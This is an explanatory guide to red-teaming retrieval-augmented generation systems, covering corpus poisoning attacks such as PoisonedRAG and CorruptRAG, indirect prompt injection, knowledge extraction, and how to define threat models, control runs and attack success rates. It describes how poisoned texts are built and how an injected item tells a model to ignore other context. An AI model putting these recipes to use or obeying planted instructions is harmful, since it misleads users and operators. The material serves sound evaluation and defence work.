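# Red-teaming retrieval-augmented systems: evaluation design, success-rate reporting and reproducibility

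## How retrieval-augmented systems work and where they can be attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date, and the model tends to fill gaps in it with plausible but made-up claims. Looking up documents when a question is asked reduces both problems, and it lets a company use a general-purpose model on its own manuals and records without retraining it. Search engines that write out their answers, shopping assistants and corporate help desks work this way.

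The same design also exposes the system to outsiders, because anyone who can add text to the document collection may get it in front of the model without needing access to the model itself. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is a common way to learn how serious this risk is. Understanding the results requires knowing what each part of the system does, so it helps to follow one question through the whole system.

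### One question from start to finish

Halden, an invented company, sells home routers and runs an online help desk. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return a router?" The help desk relies on a collection of documents, called the corpus, which contains the returns policy, the product manuals, a few thousand closed support tickets and the posts from a customer forum.

Before a user asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, the pieces that the system indexes and retrieves as units. Developers choose the chunk size. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, treated each paragraph of the English Wikipedia as one chunk, which produced 20,464,398 chunks. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used chunks of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and let neighbouring chunks share 64 or 100 tokens, so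 that a fact that crosses a boundary appears whole in at least one chunk. The overlap also affects security, because a sentence in the shared stretch is indexed twice and has two chances of being retrieved.

An encoder, usually a small neural network, then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores these lists. When the customer's question comes in, an encoder converts it as well, and the retriever scores each chunk T against the question Q:

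S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts (often the same encoder), and Sim measures how close two embeddings are, commonly by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is encoded as (0.8, 0.6), the returns policy as (0.6, 0.8) and a page on installation as (1, 0), the question's dot product is 0.96 with the policy and 0.80 with the installation page, so the policy ranks higher. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. Instead of embeddings, some retrievers use BM25, an older formula, still widely used, that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

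Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that compares the shortlisted documents with the question again and reorders them. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a pipeline to study attacks on product recommendations. The retriever passed on ten candidates, and a language model reordered them and kept only the top five. In such a system, the top-k that affects the answer is the five left after reranking.

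Software then assembles the prompt by joining a fixed instruction (answer from the documents below), the surviving chunks and the customer's question into one long text. The generator, which is the language model itself, processes this text and writes the answer, "thirty days". It receives the company's instruction, the policy page and a stranger's forum post as tokens in a single sequence. Developers train models to give the company's instruction more weight than anything in a retrieved document, but this learned tendency can fail.

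The generator can also draw on its training instead of the retrieved chunks. An and colleagues gave eleven models harmless questions together with five randomly chosen, irrelevant paragraphs. A model that used only those paragraphs should have answered nothing correctly. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 0.3%, so models differ greatly in how much they use knowledge from training. At Halden, the thirty days might come from the policy page or from the model's training data about shops in general.

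### Where an adversary can act

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. The attacker starts with the content of the corpus in 42 papers, the retrieval step in 5 and the assembled context in 1. The other 16 are about extracting private content. These counts reflect researchers' attention and are weak evidence of how often each attack occurs in practice. The survey team also screened the papers partly with a language model. The main protection works on the corpus itself in only 4 of the survey's 56 papers on defences.

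An attacker outside the company can mostly act only through documents and queries. Anybody can post on Halden's forum, and the text of a customer's support ticket enters the corpus once the ticket closes. An employee with a grudge can edit the returns policy directly. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), whose experiment is the worked example in later sections, lists similar routes into public corpora: malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news posts, purpose-built websites and insiders. It also cites an earlier, deliberately conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

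A poisoned document is a text that an attacker places in the corpus to change the system's output. It has to score well enough to reach the top-k for the targeted question, then influence the generator despite any legitimate chunks retrieved with it. Once placed, it persists and can affect every customer who asks that question.

Queries need less access. An attacker who has only the customer's chat box can phrase questions so that the retriever brings up chunks meant for staff and the generator repeats them. Subtler versions never get the text out at all and only establish whether a particular document is in the corpus, which may be damaging enough if the document is a complaint or a medical file. (A further route is to tamper with the retriever or the generator during training. That takes access to the company's suppliers or engineers, and it stays in the background here.)

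What the attacker wants usually falls under one of these headings:

- A false answer: customers read that returns close after seven days, or get a fraudster's number for refunds.
- A refusal or a useless answer: the customer learns nothing, although the policy page is in the index.
- Obedience to planted instructions, known as indirect prompt injection: the model follows an order hidden in a retrieved chunk as if its user had given it.
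- Extraction of private documents: someone obtains text from the corpus that they have no right to see.
- Harmful content: the answer contains abuse, dangerous advice or some other material that the operator forbids.

The list mixes goals with methods, since a planted instruction can serve any of the other goals. In *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language benchmark, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) provoked refusals with fake safety warnings that described the genuine evidence as distorted. They point out that operators easily mistake such refusals for the ordinary limits of the system. The same benchmark represents toxic content with covert advertising, which few filters for abusive language would catch. As an example of extraction, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential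 document that was supposedly gone. A tester therefore has to write down what counts as success for each goal separately. A wrong number of days is easy to check, but a refusal can be attributed to the attacker's document only if the system would have answered without it.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A red team can do two quite different jobs.

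Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. Suppose a tester puts a single forum post into a copy of Halden's corpus, asks the question about returns, and gets the false answer "seven days". This shows that the system, in the state tested, can give a false answer because of a forum post, even if the tester picked the easiest question and discarded ninety-nine other versions of the post. Halden can then start on a fix. But a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a team's findings can depend on its make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available.

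The other job is to measure how often the failure happens, and here the ninety-nine discarded posts matter very much. A frequency is a frequency among something. The tester has to name a population (which questions, which kind of attacker, which version of the system) and then draw a sample from it by a rule fixed in advance. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR. In its simplest form:

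ASR = target questions on which the attack succeeded ÷ target questions attacked

A target question is one whose answer the attacker is trying to change. If testers attack 20 questions and a judge, human or automatic, counts 7 successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 7/20, or 35%.

That 35% describes 20 questions, and whether it also applies to Halden's customers depends on where those questions came from. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate the gap with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those numbers describe the trial's participants, but the claim that the new treatment is better extends to patients outside the trial and needs further support. The number of cases also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats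 the standard statistical warning that small evaluations leave wide margins of uncertainty.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming developed as a way to find failures. Testers increasingly use it to measure how often failures occur, but the methods that suit the first purpose do not suit the second well. Engineers want to see the most striking failures, but a collection of them is a poor basis for calculating a failure rate.

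### Why testing the language model alone is not enough

Attacking only the generator saves work but can miss unsafe behavior that appears when retrieval is on. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first with no documents and then with five unpoisoned Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 had retrieved for each question. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled the answers safe or unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with it, and eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently once retrieval was on.

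The team checked the retrieved document sets and found unsafe material in only 5.3% of them, so unsafe documents seem unlikely to be the main cause. The table shows the cases separately for four of the models.

| Share of unsafe answers (An and colleagues) | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
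| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents are much more likely than harmless ones to lead to an unsafe answer, but they are rare, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless documents. In one case the model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. The authors suspect that safety training mostly covers bare questions and carries over poorly to summarising sources, which seems plausible, though they did not test it directly. Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception only because it was bad at the task, and it also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents provided.

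These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are not estimates of today's risk. They matter for test design because they changed so much when only the system around the model changed. They can also move in the other direction. An and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts until the prompts broke Llama-3-8B without retrieval. When they tried the same prompts with retrieval, most attempts failed. A test of the bare model can therefore miss failures that the full system has and report others that it doesn't have.

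Changing the retrieval settings while keeping the same generator also changes the result. Pereira and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, two chunk sizes, two overlaps and two generators. On average, going from k = 2 to k = 5 raised the chance that a poisoned chunk reached the top-k by about 9 percentage points. Replacing BM25 with a retriever that follows links between documents lowered it by about 17 points, and switching from one question set to the other changed it by about 10. The comparison of retrievers calls for some caution because the team wrote its poisoned texts to share many words with the question, which raises their BM25 scores. Whether the attack then succeeded depended heavily on the generator and on how many of the databases contained poisoned texts.

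Increasing k, the number of chunks retrieved, can raise or lower an attack's success rate. A poisoned document is more likely to be retrieved when k is larger, but the additional chunks retrieved with it can also reduce its influence on the answer. In PoisonedRAG, where the attackers planted five texts per question, the success rate fell once k exceeded five because every additional chunk was clean. The net effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, which the tester chooses.

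A poisoned chunk's rank alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested a single-document attack across several embedding retrievers and found that the success rate did not track how often the poisoned chunk ranked first. Each figure comes from one run without error margins, so small differences mean little. The paper sensibly attributes the mismatch to which other documents are retrieved, the order they appear in, and how the model resolves contradictions between them. If Halden measures its ASR in March with k = 3 and adds the customer forum to the corpus in April, it needs a new measurement, even though the language model is the same.

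## Defining the attack and the comparison conditions

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the system. Halden's testers will succeed far more often if they may rewrite the returns policy than if they may only write one forum post, and a reader who doesn't know which they did can't interpret their figure. Testers therefore write a threat model before the first run. It states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and the test plan adds a rule for deciding when an attempt has succeeded. For a test with forum posts, Halden's plan might read:

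- Goal: customers who ask about returns get the answer "seven days".
- Knowledge of the retriever: the attacker knows that the help desk uses embeddings, but not which encoder.
- Access to the corpus: the attacker can read and write forum posts, but cannot see support tickets.
- Inserted documents: one post per target question.
- Permitted attempts: the attacker may try ten drafts on a model of their own and none on Halden's help desk.
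- Success criterion: the answer gives seven days as the return period. An answer that offers both seven and thirty days does not count.

If the testers settle any of these points after seeing results, they can unintentionally choose the version that gives the figure they expected. The number of attempts is especially easy to leave out. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of working on the live system, independently of the others. An attacker who may place one draft succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who may place ten, one after another, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two teams could therefore report 10% and 65% as the success rate of the same attack.

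### PoisonedRAG as a test design

PoisonedRAG is a useful design to study because Zou and colleagues spell out nearly all of these choices. Their attacker picks M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then adds a set G of poisoned texts to the corpus D. The attacker tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) · Σᵢ I( LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ )

E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the top-k chunks the retriever returns for question i from the corpus with the poisoned texts added. LLM(…) is the answer the generator writes from those chunks. I(…) equals 1 if that answer matches the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The whole expression is the ASR, so the attacker optimises the same quantity that the testers measure.

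Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from the formula. The retrieval condition requires a poisoned text to reach the top-k for its question. The generation condition requires the generator to give the false answer when that text is its only context. These conditions can conflict, since a text identical to the question would rank very high but contain no false claim. The team therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition.

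GPT-4 writes the part with the false claim, in about 30 words. The team then checks whether a model given only this part produces the false answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 tries again, up to fifty times. It needed 1.24 to 2.69 tries on average, depending on the question set. All of these attempts run on the attacker's own model, and the system under attack receives only the finished texts.

The part meant for the retriever depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box setting, the attacker can't see the retriever's parameters or query it, so they rely on the wording of the target question. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters and adjusts the text until its embedding is closer to the question's. Zou and colleagues justify this stronger attacker by arguing that many real systems use publicly available retrievers and that, under Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography,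 a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret.

The team ran the attack on three public question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO draws on web pages found through Bing. For each question, the attacker inserted five texts into the corpus, the retriever returned the top five texts, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. Each success rate covers 100 factual questions with short, definite answers.

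| Question set | Texts in corpus | Correct answers without attack | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters brought no advantage here, and attackers who knew them did slightly worse on two datasets. The team suspects that the optimisation slightly damages the meaning of the text, and that opening the text with the question also makes the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer. Black-box success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight generators tested. Those generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates describe models from that period.

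### What the assumptions give the attacker and what they withhold

The generator receives only the five retrieved texts, so the relevant proportion is the number of poisoned texts to k, the number retrieved. On Natural Questions, five poisoned texts in a corpus of 2.7 million took 96% of the retrieved places on average, so PaLM 2 seldom received a genuine passage alongside the false ones. This also explains why corpus size barely matters. When Zou and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 texts, it succeeded 95%, 100% and 94% of the time on the three sets of questions.

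Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to this budget. They had GPT-4o-mini check the top five texts retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries without an attack. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer, so an attacker with five texts outnumbers the genuine evidence almost automatically. They then reran PoisonedRAG with one text per question. On Natural Questions, the black-box version succeeded on 54% of questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, 69% with GPT-4o-mini, 52% with GPT-4o and 58% with GPT-4-turbo.

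For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zou and colleagues had reported 92% with five texts. The two experiments come from different teams and may differ in more than the number of poisoned texts, since providers update models under the same name, so the 38-point gap can't be attributed to that alone. The retriever still returned the single poisoned text 99% of the time, so most failures occurred in the generator, which now had four other passages to draw on.

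The same paper proposes CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with a single text that both discredits the correct answer and asserts the false one. Across three question sets, four generators and two variants, it succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions. To discredit the correct answer, the attacker must know it. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because the attacker could ask the system beforehand, but their threat model rules out queries to the system's language model. The assumption may be harmless in practice, since an attacker could look up the answers to many factual questions elsewhere, but a test plan should state where the knowledge comes from. CorruptRAG requires fewer documents than PoisonedRAG but more information, so neither attacker is simply weaker than the other.

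Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the target question. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that attacks tied to a particular query would require something like live surveillance of conversations, followed by writing and inserting a text in time. It adds that an operator could defeat such attacks just by freezing the corpus. The paper proposes DirtyRAG, a query-blind attack, in which the attacker prepares texts without seeing the query that will retrieve them. *MIRAGE* (2025) also says that attackers rarely know exact user queries in advance, and proposes a different query-agnostic attack.

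The surveillance argument seems too strong for a help desk. An attacker can guess without spying on Halden's customers that some of them will ask how long they have to return a router, but can't predict the wording. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of wording, although they present the test as a defence. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each target question in five ways and left the poisoned texts unchanged. The black-box ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Knowing the exact wording therefore added roughly 6 to 12 percentage points in that setting. Knowing the subject matters much more, and a query-blind test is the right one where an attacker can't guess the subject, as with an internal research archive.

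Other assumptions restrict the attacker. In PoisonedRAG the attacker can't read the corpus and so doesn't know which genuine passages the poisoned texts have to outrank. The attacker also can't query the retriever or the generator, and never learns whether a text worked. Halden would face a less restricted attacker in this respect, because anyone can question a public help desk repeatedly and revise a forum post until the answer changes.

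Papers use the label "black-box" for quite different kinds of access. In *RIPRAG* (2025), the attacker improves the poisoned document by learning from the target system's outputs. In *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), the attacker can see which documents the system returns and trains a substitute retriever on them. In a small test with 50 random queries, that attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against two more elaborate retrieval pipelines. The attacker in *The RAG Paradox* (2025) doesn't know the query, the retriever or the corpus, but does know where the system's documents come from. A plan that lists each thing the attacker can see and send is more useful than one that only says "black-box".

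The plan should also specify the system under attack. Zou and colleagues also tested their black-box texts on an agent, a language model that works in steps and can search several times before answering. With the same budget of five texts, the attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions from the three sets.

### Control runs

A success rate needs something to compare it with. Suppose that 7 of Halden's 20 target questions get the attacker's answer after the posts go in. The testers then run the same questions on the untouched corpus, and 2 of those 7 get the same false answer there as well, perhaps because an outdated policy page is still in the index. The posts then account for 5 of the 20 failures at most, which is 25% instead of 35%. (Because a generator can answer the same question differently on different days, the testers should repeat both runs before trusting such a small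 difference.)

This run without an attack is the clean baseline, and how much it matters depends on the success criterion. PaLM 2 with retrieval answered 30% of the Natural Questions items incorrectly without an attack. If Zou and colleagues had counted every wrong answer as a success, their ASR would have started at 30%. They counted only the false answer that the attacker had chosen, which a system is unlikely to produce by accident. The baseline matters more when success means a refusal, because systems also refuse some questions when there is no attack.

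Giving the model only the question, without retrieval, shows what the generator does from training. If it already answers "seven days" or gives dangerous advice, the documents aren't the source of the problem. In the clean retrieval condition, the system retrieves as usual from a corpus without planted texts. When the attack comes through documents, clean retrieval and the clean baseline are the same run. When the attack comes through the query, the baseline uses an ordinary question, while clean retrieval uses the hostile question with ordinary documents.

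Inserted texts add a false claim and also push genuine passages out of the top-k. A dummy run, which inserts texts without the false claim, separates these two effects. One of Zou and colleagues' comparison attacks can serve as a dummy run. It filled the top five with texts that contained no false claim, and the attacker's answer appeared for only 2% to 6% of questions. Pushing out the genuine passages was not enough to produce that answer. It could well be enough to make a system refuse, so a dummy run is even more important when testing for refusals.

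Testers should also include the simplest attack they can think of. If an elaborate attack succeeds on 60% of questions and a crude one on 58%, the system is easy to attack and the elaborate method adds little. Published comparisons suggest that the ranking of attacks can depend on the budget, meaning the number of texts the attacker inserts per question. With five texts per question and PaLM 2, PoisonedRAG beat a plain prompt injection on all three question sets. With one text per question, Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in all twelve combinations of question set and generator. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, the injection succeeded on 76% of questions and black-box PoisonedRAG on 54%. The two comparisons also used different generators, so the budget may not be the only cause. Either way, a claim that an attack outperforms earlier ones applies only to the threat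 model tested.

Questions that the attacker did not target serve as a further control, for side effects. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 of them from Natural Questions. In the black-box setting, the retriever returned a poisoned text for 0.3% of these questions, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box setting, it returned one for 0.9%, and 0.4% of the answers changed. The attack therefore does little damage beyond its target questions, but an operator's routine checks on other questions would almost never detect it.

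### Why clean retrieval can itself change the results

Even a clean corpus can affect how safely a model answers, so not every unsafe answer can be attributed to the attacker. An and colleagues show this by comparing models with and without retrieval, with nothing planted in the corpus. The attacker is a user who asks harmful questions directly. The questions come from nine datasets and cover 16 kinds of risk, from malware to political campaigning.

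With retrieval, Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The model gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it, including misinformation and adult content, where it had previously been safe. Most questions that had produced unsafe answers without retrieval still did so with it, and other questions began to as well.

Weighting Llama-3-8B's unsafe shares for safe and unsafe documents by how often the retriever returned each kind shows how much of the 9.2% a cleaner corpus could remove:

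0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

If an operator removed every unsafe document, and the model treated the replacements like the other safe ones, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only to about 7.9%. Adding safe documents also raised the rate in several other models, from 0.3% to 7.8% for Llama-2-7B, from 1.8% to 6.9% for Llama-3-70B and from 20.5% to 35.0% for Mistral-V0.3. The rate for Zephyr, whose developers had left out the safety training, changed little, from 38.5% without documents to 36.7% with safe ones.

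The model misused the passage on GPS trackers, but in some other samples that An and colleagues read, it added harmful material from its own training. It did so even though it had been instructed to use only the documents, and it withheld the same material when given the question alone. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably, and more documents tended to make it worse.

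The runs with retrieval used a different instruction from the runs without it, which makes it harder to tell whether the documents or the wording changed the unsafe share. Two of the team's other results suggest that the documents have an effect of their own. Telling the model that it could also use its own knowledge made almost no difference to the unsafe share, and the share rose with the number of documents, where the instruction presumably stayed the same. A direct check would keep the retrieval instruction and supply irrelevant paragraphs with each harmful question. If the unsafe share remained high, the instruction would be the likely cause.

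The run without retrieval is still useful for comparing models. Their order from safest to least safe was much the same in both conditions, except for Gemma-7B. But the run is a poor guide to the level of risk, because models that were almost equally safe without retrieval differed by several points with it. The clean baseline for a poisoning test therefore has to come from the complete system, with its real instruction and usual number of chunks.

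An and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) worked better when optimised with the retrieved documents in context. But changing the prompt can change which documents the system retrieves, and the prompt then no longer fits its context. Testers who compare a hostile query with an ordinary one therefore need to record which chunks each retrieved.

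### Success criteria for different goals

*SafeRAG*, the Chinese-language benchmark, shows how closely a success criterion has to match the attacker's goal. Liang and colleagues built it from 100 questions about news articles, each with at least eight genuine passages that together answer it, and attacked the questions in four ways. In the conflict attack, a planted passage contradicts a genuine one. In the advertising attack, the planted passage carries a covert promotion, and in the refusal attack, it carries a fake warning. For these three attacks, the ASR rises with the share of telltale keywords that appear in the answer, such as the product's name or the words of a refusal.

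The fourth attack, which Liang and colleagues call silver noise, has no keywords. It floods the context with passages that each contain part of the answer, so that the system's reply becomes thin and repetitive without becoming false. To measure the lost completeness, they prepare a list of correct and incorrect statements about the topic and have a language model mark each one, using only the system's reply. They then compute an F1 score, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of statements deserving a mark that received one. A thin reply scores lower than a complete one because it gives the model less information for marking the statements correctly.

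This score falls when the attack works, while an ASR rises. The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same reply. An answer that covers every fact and recommends a particular brand in passing is a complete success for the advertiser, but it might lose no points on the list of statements.

The four attacks also had different default settings. Silver noise supplied three of six passages, and the others supplied one of two. Liang and colleagues could place attack texts in the corpus, among the retrieved passages or in the final context after filtering, and the attacks were more effective the later they entered. This is expected, since a text placed directly in the context doesn't have to be retrieved. The retriever missed roughly half of the silver noise texts placed in the corpus. A success rate from a test that skips retrieval therefore applies to an attacker with access that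 a forum user does not have.

Extraction attacks need another criterion, because the attacker plants nothing and instead tries to get text out of the system. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six such attacks on four collections, including medical conversations and company emails. The attacker sends a series of queries, each with a part that steers the retriever and usually a part that gets the generator to reproduce the retrieved text.

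One of their measures concerns how efficiently the queries explore the protected material:

retrieval effectiveness = different target items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved, counting repeats

The attack success rate (ASR) is defined separately from retrieval effectiveness. A query succeeds if a language model judges the reply informative and the retriever returned at least one item the attacker wanted. Suppose ten queries retrieve five target items each, but always the same five, and every reply is informative. The ASR is 10/10, or 100%, while retrieval effectiveness is 5/50, or 10%. If the archive holds 10,000 documents, the attack has exposed at most five of them, and a privacy officer would care much more about that number than about the ASR.

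The choice of conditions also affects which attack appears more effective. With no defence, DGEA, an attack that optimises its queries to reach new parts of the collection, had an average retrieval effectiveness of 60.9%. IKEA, which asks natural-sounding questions, had 24.5%. When Qi and colleagues had the retriever discard items below a minimum similarity to the query, DGEA dropped to 24.0% and IKEA rose to 31.3%. IKEA's score probably rose because the filter also removes items from the denominator.

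Knowledge of the retriever made little difference in PoisonedRAG, but it mattered a great deal here for DGEA, which worked well only when the attacker had the same embedding model as the target system. IKEA did about equally well with or without that model. Because the effect of this knowledge depends on the attack, the safest choice is to test each attack both with and without it.

| Goal | What counts as success | What the rate counts |
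|---|---|---|
| False answer (Zou and colleagues) | The answer contains the attacker's chosen answer | Target questions |
| Covert advertising or refusal (Liang and colleagues) | Keywords of the attack appear in the answer | Attack keywords |
| Thin answer (Liang and colleagues) | No yes-or-no verdict: the F1 score falls | Statements marked from the reply |
| Harmful content (An and colleagues) | A classifier labels the answer unsafe | Harmful questions |
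| Extraction (Qi and colleagues) | The reply is informative and the retriever returned a target item | Attacker's queries |

Three of these works call their result an attack success rate, but the rates count different things, so their percentages are not comparable. Suppose Halden measures 35% for false answers, 5% for refusals and 60% for extraction. The average, 33%, is meaningless because it mixes shares of customers' questions with a share of queries that an intruder chose to send. Halden also could not use it to decide what to repair first, because success rates do not measure harm. One leaked complaint containing a customer's address could do more harm than a dozen wrong return periods.

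## Measuring retrieval and answer generation separately

To change an answer, a poisoned document has to reach the top-k and then influence the generator. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show at which step an attack failed, although an operator would respond differently to each failure.

### Splitting the success rate into stages

Let r be the share of target questions for which at least one poisoned document reaches the generator, and let s be the attack's success rate on those questions. On the remaining questions the generator receives no poisoned document but may give the attacker's answer anyway, and b is the share of them on which it does. Every target question belongs to one group or the other, so the ASR is the average of s and b, weighted by the size of the groups:

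ASR = r·s + (1 − r)·b

Halden's 35% could break down like this. A forum post reached the generator for 12 of the 20 target questions, and 6 of those 12 got the answer "seven days". Of the other 8 questions, 1 got it too, because of the outdated policy page. Then r = 12/20, s = 6/12 and b = 1/8:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35

The clean baseline is still needed alongside the formula. In Halden's clean run, the system already gave the false answer to 2 of the 7 questions. One of these is counted in b, but the other is among the 6 successes in s, and the post may not have changed the answer to that question.

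Two systems can have the same ASR for opposite reasons. Suppose Halden tests two versions of its help desk, and b is zero for both:

| | r | s | ASR | ASR if r rose to 1 | ASR if s rose to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% | 90% | 50% |
| Version B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 50% | 90% |

In version A, the generator gives the false answer nearly every time it receives a poisoned post. Halden should look for a model that handles contradictory sources better, or instruct the model to prefer policy pages to forum posts. In version B, a poisoned post reaches the generator for almost every question, so Halden would gain more by keeping the forum out of searches about policy. An attacker who learned to write posts that the retriever always returns could double the success rate against version A but raise it by only five percentage points against version B.

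These projections assume that s stays the same when r changes, which it may not. A poisoned document gets into the top-k most easily for questions on which the corpus has little else, and the generator may also be easiest to mislead on those questions. s also depends on how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned. When Zou and colleagues varied this number among five retrieved texts, the ASR rose with it and was very high once more than three were poisoned. If an attacker may insert several documents, testers should therefore report s separately for each number of poisoned documents retrieved.

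### PoisonedRAG's comparison attacks

A black-box PoisonedRAG text has two parts, the target question and a false passage. Zou and colleagues also inserted each part alone. For comparison, they tested GCG, which optimises a text only for its effect on the generator. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, with five inserted texts per question and PaLM 2 as the generator.

| Inserted text | F1 | ASR |
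|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.00 | 3% |
| False passage alone | 0.48 | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 0.96 | 97% |
| Text optimised only for the generator (GCG) | 0.00 | 2% |

Repeating the question on its own tests retrieval alone, because the repeated text fills every retrieved place but contains no false claim. The false passage on its own works well when it is retrieved, but genuine texts fill more than half of the places. Attack texts that combine the two fill nearly all the places and succeed almost every time.

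The same value in the F1 column can correspond to different values of r, though the two are easily confused. Precision is the share of the top-k that is poisoned, recall is the share of the inserted texts that the retriever returns, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). With five inserted texts and k = 5, precision and recall are equal, so F1 is the average share of the five places that poisoned texts take. An F1 of 0.48 means an average of 2.4 poisoned texts per question. In that case, r would be 1 if the retriever returned two or three poisoned texts for every question, but 0.48 if it returned all five for 48% of the questions and none for the rest.

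The success rates narrow this range. The GCG texts took none of the places, so their 2% is a rough estimate of b. Even if the false passage always misled the generator (s = 1), an ASR of 69% would require

r ≥ (0.69 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.68

The false passage alone therefore reached the generator for at least two-thirds of the questions, and s was between 0.69 and 1. For the combined text, s was at least 0.97. These figures don't show whether including the question also makes the generator more likely to give the false answer, as the team suspects, or helps only with retrieval. Counting the questions with at least one poisoned text in the top five would narrow the range for s.

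How much adding the question helps also depends on the question set. On MS-MARCO, it raised the ASR from 57% to 91%. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone already took 99% of the places and succeeded on every question, so adding the question could not raise the ASR further.

### Attacks that fail before they reach the generator

If r is zero, it doesn't matter how persuasive the poisoned text is. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested indirect prompt injection on 11 public search collections, ranging from financial questions to scientific abstracts. For each of 100 ordinary queries per collection, they inserted one malicious item that told the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". Items that hadn't been adapted to the query never reached the top five results in any collection.

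This seems to contradict the 69% for PoisonedRAG's false passage, which nobody had optimised for retrieval either, but the difference is probably due to subject matter. A false passage about the returns period is still about returns, so its embedding lies close to the question's, whereas a general order to answer "Yes" is unrelated to the query. PoisonedRAG also used five texts per question instead of one. The finding therefore applies to planted instructions and shouldn't reassure an operator worried about false claims.

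It also gives little protection against an attacker who makes an effort. With a short prefix optimised for the query, the same item reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but competition from clean documents did. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the query and the fifth-ranked clean document. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this similarity averaged about 0.64 and the optimised item always reached the top five. On MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the item reached the top five and 0.82 for those where it didn't. An operator can calculate this similarity without running an attack, and so easily find the questions for which r is likely to be high.

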